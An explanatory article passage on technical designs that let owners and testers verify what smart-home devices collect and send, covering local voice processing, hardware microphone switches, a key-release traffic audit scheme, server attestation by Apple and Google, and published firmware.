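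| Server that proves which software it runs | Who else receives the data, how long the company keeps it, whether the server obeys settings | Apple HomeView, probably |
| Published firmware | What the device collects and when, whether it obeys settings | Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition |
| Laboratory test with access to the servers | All five | None known |

### Keeping the data at home

Home Assistant is free software that runs on a small computer in the house and controls lights, heating and other devices. The Home Assistant Voice Preview Edition, introduced in December 2024 at $59, adds a microphone and speaker. It detects the wake word itself and sends the request over the home network to the computer, which turns the speech into text, carries out the command and produces a spoken reply. Owners have to select local transcription, because the system can also use a cloud service.

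If a voice assistant is designed to work without the internet, owners can check that it does without knowing anything about encryption. They can block both the assistant and a smart lamp from the internet at the router, then ask the assistant to turn on the lamp. If the lamp turns on, the assistant has handled the request inside the house. No company can receive or keep the recording as long as the block stays in place.

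The computer can cost more than the voice device, and setup takes time. One local option recognises only a limited set of commands but runs on cheap hardware, while free-form transcription needs a faster machine. To answer general questions, the assistant also needs a language model, which requires either a more powerful computer or a server.

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the documentation for 86 products. Eleven were described as processing data purely locally, and 66 relied on the cloud. Price was a poor guide to how informative the documentation was. SwitchBot documented that a product costing less than $120 kept facial recognition data on the device, while the documentation for some expensive Samsung appliances consisted mostly of standard legal statements.

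Local processing alone does not guarantee privacy. A television that identified a film by itself could still send the title in about 20 bytes, which would be even harder to spot in encrypted traffic than a fingerprint.

### Switches that cut the circuit

A microphone muted in software usually still has power, so a fault, an update or an attacker could unmute it. If a switch cuts the microphone's power, no software can record from it. Such a switch would have stopped Gamers Nexus from recording through the built-in microphones of the LG televisions it had taken control of. The remote controls and webcams would have needed their own switches.

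Zhang and colleagues found 14 products with a mute button that, according to the maker, electronically cuts the microphone's power. Four had a single switch for all sensors. On Google's Nest Hub Max, this was a slide switch that nobody could operate remotely. Another 18 products offered only software controls.

Owners cannot tell by saying the wake word whether a mute button cuts power to the microphone or relies on software, because the device does not respond in either case. Someone has to open the device, measure the voltage at the microphone and confirm that software cannot restore the power. This check is needed only once for each hardware version, because a software update cannot change the wiring. A camera shutter is easier to check, because the owner can see it covering the lens.

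A microphone switch adds little to the price of a device, but it protects people only while the microphone is off, and a speaker cannot detect its wake word then. Some researchers have instead proposed a microphone that has power only while someone holds a button. Neither design would work for ACR, because a television has to process the picture in order to show it.

### Keys to a device's old traffic

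Wilson, Wahby and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (2017), proposed a way for owners to read what a device has sent without being able to alter what it sends next. It works with TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted connections, and takes five steps:

1. A cheap computer on the home network, called the auditor, stores a copy of the device's encrypted traffic.
2. The owner asks the device, for example through the maker's website, to change its encryption keys.
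3. The device and the server agree on new keys, and the device waits for proof that the server has stopped accepting the old ones.
4. The device gives the auditor the old keys, together with signed hashes of everything that it and the server sent while those keys were in use.
5. The auditor checks its stored copy against the hashes and decrypts it.

The wait in the third step is needed because, if the server still accepted the old keys, anyone who had them could impersonate the device and might unlock a smart door. The hashes prevent someone from forging traffic later to incriminate the maker. The device receives notice of the inspection only after it has sent the data, so it cannot change what it sends to pass the test.

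With this scheme, a tester could probably settle the dispute over Vizio's traffic by turning ACR off, playing the same scene several times and reading what the television sent. Fingerprints look like arbitrary numbers, but similar numbers should recur each time the scene plays, while diagnostic data should not vary with the picture. The tester would still not know what Vizio did with the data.

In a prototype built on a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap single-board computer, the hashing added about 22% to the processor time needed to encrypt and send data, or about 2 seconds per gigabyte. On similar hardware, a television streaming 3 gigabytes an hour would need roughly 6 extra seconds of processor time each hour. With the lightest method tested, each change and release of keys used less than 2 milliseconds of processor time and about 1.5 kilobytes of traffic.

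Servers were a bigger obstacle. In early 2016, about 54% of the popular websites that Wilson and colleagues tested could change keys by closing the connection and opening a new one, but far fewer supported the faster methods. They expected support to improve with TLS 1.3, the next version of the protocol. But APNIC's *How effective is HTTPS/TLS usage in the consumer IoT ecosystem?* (2022) reported that most household devices still relied on TLS 1.2.

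A dishonest maker could get around the scheme by encrypting data a second time, hiding it in innocent-looking messages or adding a secret modem. An auditor would at least notice if a device added an unreadable second layer of encryption or did not release its keys. The scheme also needs the maker's cooperation. Wilson and colleagues said that all of the many companies they had consulted responded positively, but almost a decade later no maker of televisions, speakers or appliances appears to have adopted it.

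### Servers that prove which software they run

Once data reaches a server, owners normally have only the company's word for what happens to it. Remote attestation lets a server prove which software it is running. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system of this kind for AI requests that are too demanding for the user's own device:

1. Apple computes a measurement, which is a kind of hash, of each version of the server software and adds it to a public log. Nobody can remove an entry without detection.
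2. The server's security hardware allows only software that Apple has signed to run. The server issues a signed statement, called an attestation, containing the measurement of its software and a public encryption key.
3. The user's device checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the log. If it finds no match, it sends that server nothing.
4. If the measurement matches, the device encrypts the request so that only servers it has checked can read it. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address from Apple.
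5. The server decrypts the request, sends back an answer and deletes the data. It has no remote login for staff, and whenever it restarts, it discards the keys to its storage.
6. Researchers download the published software, confirm that it has the measurement in the log, and look for code that could keep or leak data.

Without the last step, the attestation would prove very little, because a server could truthfully attest that it was running software that stores every request forever. Apple publishes each version within 90 days of logging it, so people may use a version before any outsider has examined it. If that version turned out to leak data, the log would still show that Apple had approved it.

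Private Cloud Compute probably now serves a household device. HomeView, a 7-inch home display, went on sale on November 13, 2026, with a new version of Apple's assistant called Siri AI, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple unveils Apple HomeView* (2026). Siri AI is part of Apple Intelligence, which Apple says combines on-device processing with Private Cloud Compute. MacRumors' *Which Apple Home Devices Get Siri AI, and When* (2026) reported that some of Apple's home products would not have Siri AI at launch.

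Keeping all of this processing at home would be difficult. The Next Web (2026) reports that the rebuilt Siri uses a model with 1.2 trillion parameters, which would take up 1.2 terabytes at one byte per parameter. The model runs on Nvidia hardware in Google's data centres, while simpler requests stay on the device or go to Apple's own servers.

#### What the proof leaves out

Attestation covers only the servers that provide it. It does not show what HomeView's microphone records, what the display sends to other servers, or what another company does with a request Siri passes to it. The software can also contain unnoticed flaws. Apple offers up to $1 million for finding the most serious ones, according to AppleInsider.

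Users also have to trust whoever controls the keys that sign the attestations. Trail of Bits, a security firm, objected in *PCC* (2024) that the guarantees are limited because Apple effectively owns these keys. Apple also writes the software on the user's device that checks the attestations. If Apple as a company decided to cheat, it probably could, although the cheating would be harder to hide than an ordinary change to a server.

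The servers in Google's data centres may be slightly better in this respect. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, attestation for the components most capable of leaking data depends on at least two independent suppliers. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident record of the hardware. But it was still phasing in the full set of protections during a preview in summer 2026.

Apple also published a conventional audit by an outside auditor of its controls over the system that prepares these servers for use (Apple, 2026). The audit covers the year to April 30, 2026, which ended before Apple announced the servers in Google's data centres.

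Google introduced a similar system, *Private AI Compute*, in November 2025. It also uses attestation and, according to InfoQ (2025), outside relays to hide IP addresses. The Hacker News (2025) quotes an assessment that found the system robustly limited the exposure of users' data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so". Google said at the launch that it planned to allow deeper independent verification later. The early uses TechInformed lists are Pixel phone features, and there is no sign that Gemini for Home uses the system. Google keeps Gemini for Home requests when Home History is on, so it could not guarantee that its servers delete them all immediately.

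A television maker could use attestation to prove that its server discards fingerprints from households that have opted out. Nobody can determine this from network traffic, and no television maker is known to offer such proof. The main drawback would be that staff could not log in to the servers when something breaks. A company that deleted every request could also no longer use those requests to improve its software or sell advertising.

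### Published firmware and laboratory tests

If a maker publishes the source code of its firmware, programmers can see when a device uses its microphone and what it does after an opt-out. A reproducible build helps them check that the device runs the published code. The maker removes anything that would vary between builds, such as the date, so that anyone who compiles the same code with the same tools gets an identical file. If this file has the same hash as the official update, the update contains nothing beyond the published code.

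A tester has to confirm which update a device has installed. This is simpler with the Home Assistant device, because owners can compile its open-source firmware and install it themselves. Apple publishes the finished software for its Private Cloud Compute servers but only some of the source code, so researchers have to decompile the software to work out much of what it does.

Television makers are unlikely to publish everything, since their software contains code licensed from other companies. An accredited laboratory could instead examine the code in confidence, along with the maker's servers and its contracts with advertisers. Only this design could answer all five questions, but existing certificates mostly cover security. For example, Singapore reserves the highest level of its voluntary label for devices that have passed simulated attacks by an approved laboratory.

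A privacy test would need much wider access, and the laboratory would have to repeat it after major updates. The laboratory should buy its test devices in ordinary shops, because a maker could supply specially prepared ones. The maker would normally pay for the test, which would create the same conflict of interest as in the Vizio assessments.

### What makers could object to

Makers can reasonably object that attackers could also use any feature that lets owners read traffic. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of the intercepting proxies tested exposed the devices behind them to attack. Their own scheme avoids the most serious risk because old keys cannot be used to send commands. But anyone who obtained those keys and a copy of the traffic could watch old camera footage, and a controlling partner could use them to spy on the household. A device could reduce this risk by keeping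 the function off by default and visibly alerting everyone at home when someone turns it on.

Trade secrets are a better argument against publishing firmware than against releasing old encryption keys. Decrypted traffic might reveal what a fingerprint looks like, but not the reference library or the software that searches it. A competitor can already buy a television and take it apart. A maker that collects more data than it admits may have a stronger reason for secrecy, because the traffic could embarrass it.

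Most owners would never use any of these tools, since someone who never opens the privacy menu will not decrypt network traffic. *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes* (Albayaydh, Flechais and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that people often accept permissive default settings because they do not know about the alternatives, cannot find them or do not understand them.

### Could a few testers check for everyone?

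Wilson and colleagues reply that a few audits by consumer organisations and researchers would benefit all owners, because makers would not know which devices auditors might inspect. The cost would be small if all owners shared it. The $70,000 that Gamers Nexus and its partners reportedly spent on LG televisions is about a thirtieth of a cent for each of LG's 216 million sets.

Only three cases are available, but they suggest that a company has a much harder time dismissing a finding when testers can read the device's traffic. LG promised an update in 2013 after one owner read his television's traffic, and Vidaa added a login requirement in 2026 after researchers found its unencrypted viewing data. Vizio's traffic was encrypted, so the company could call it diagnostic data, and that dispute remained unresolved.

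The argument also assumes that the tested devices behave like everyone else's. Suppose one in 100 televisions of a certain model keeps sending fingerprints after its owner opts out. Testers who examined 300 randomly chosen sets would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the maker did this to only one set in a million, their chance would be about 0.03%. A few testers could therefore discover a practice that affects ordinary customers, but would almost certainly miss surveillance of a particular person. They would also have to test each country and major software version separately.

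Testers also need makers to build these designs, and companies that earn money from data on what people watch have little reason to do so voluntarily. The EU's Data Act already requires new connected products to give users direct access to their data where relevant and feasible. But a device could leave something out of the copy it makes for its owner and still send it to the maker. For this reason, Wilson and colleagues rejected a design in which the device sends the auditor a separate copy. Old keys provide more reliable evidence because they decrypt the traffic that the maker received.
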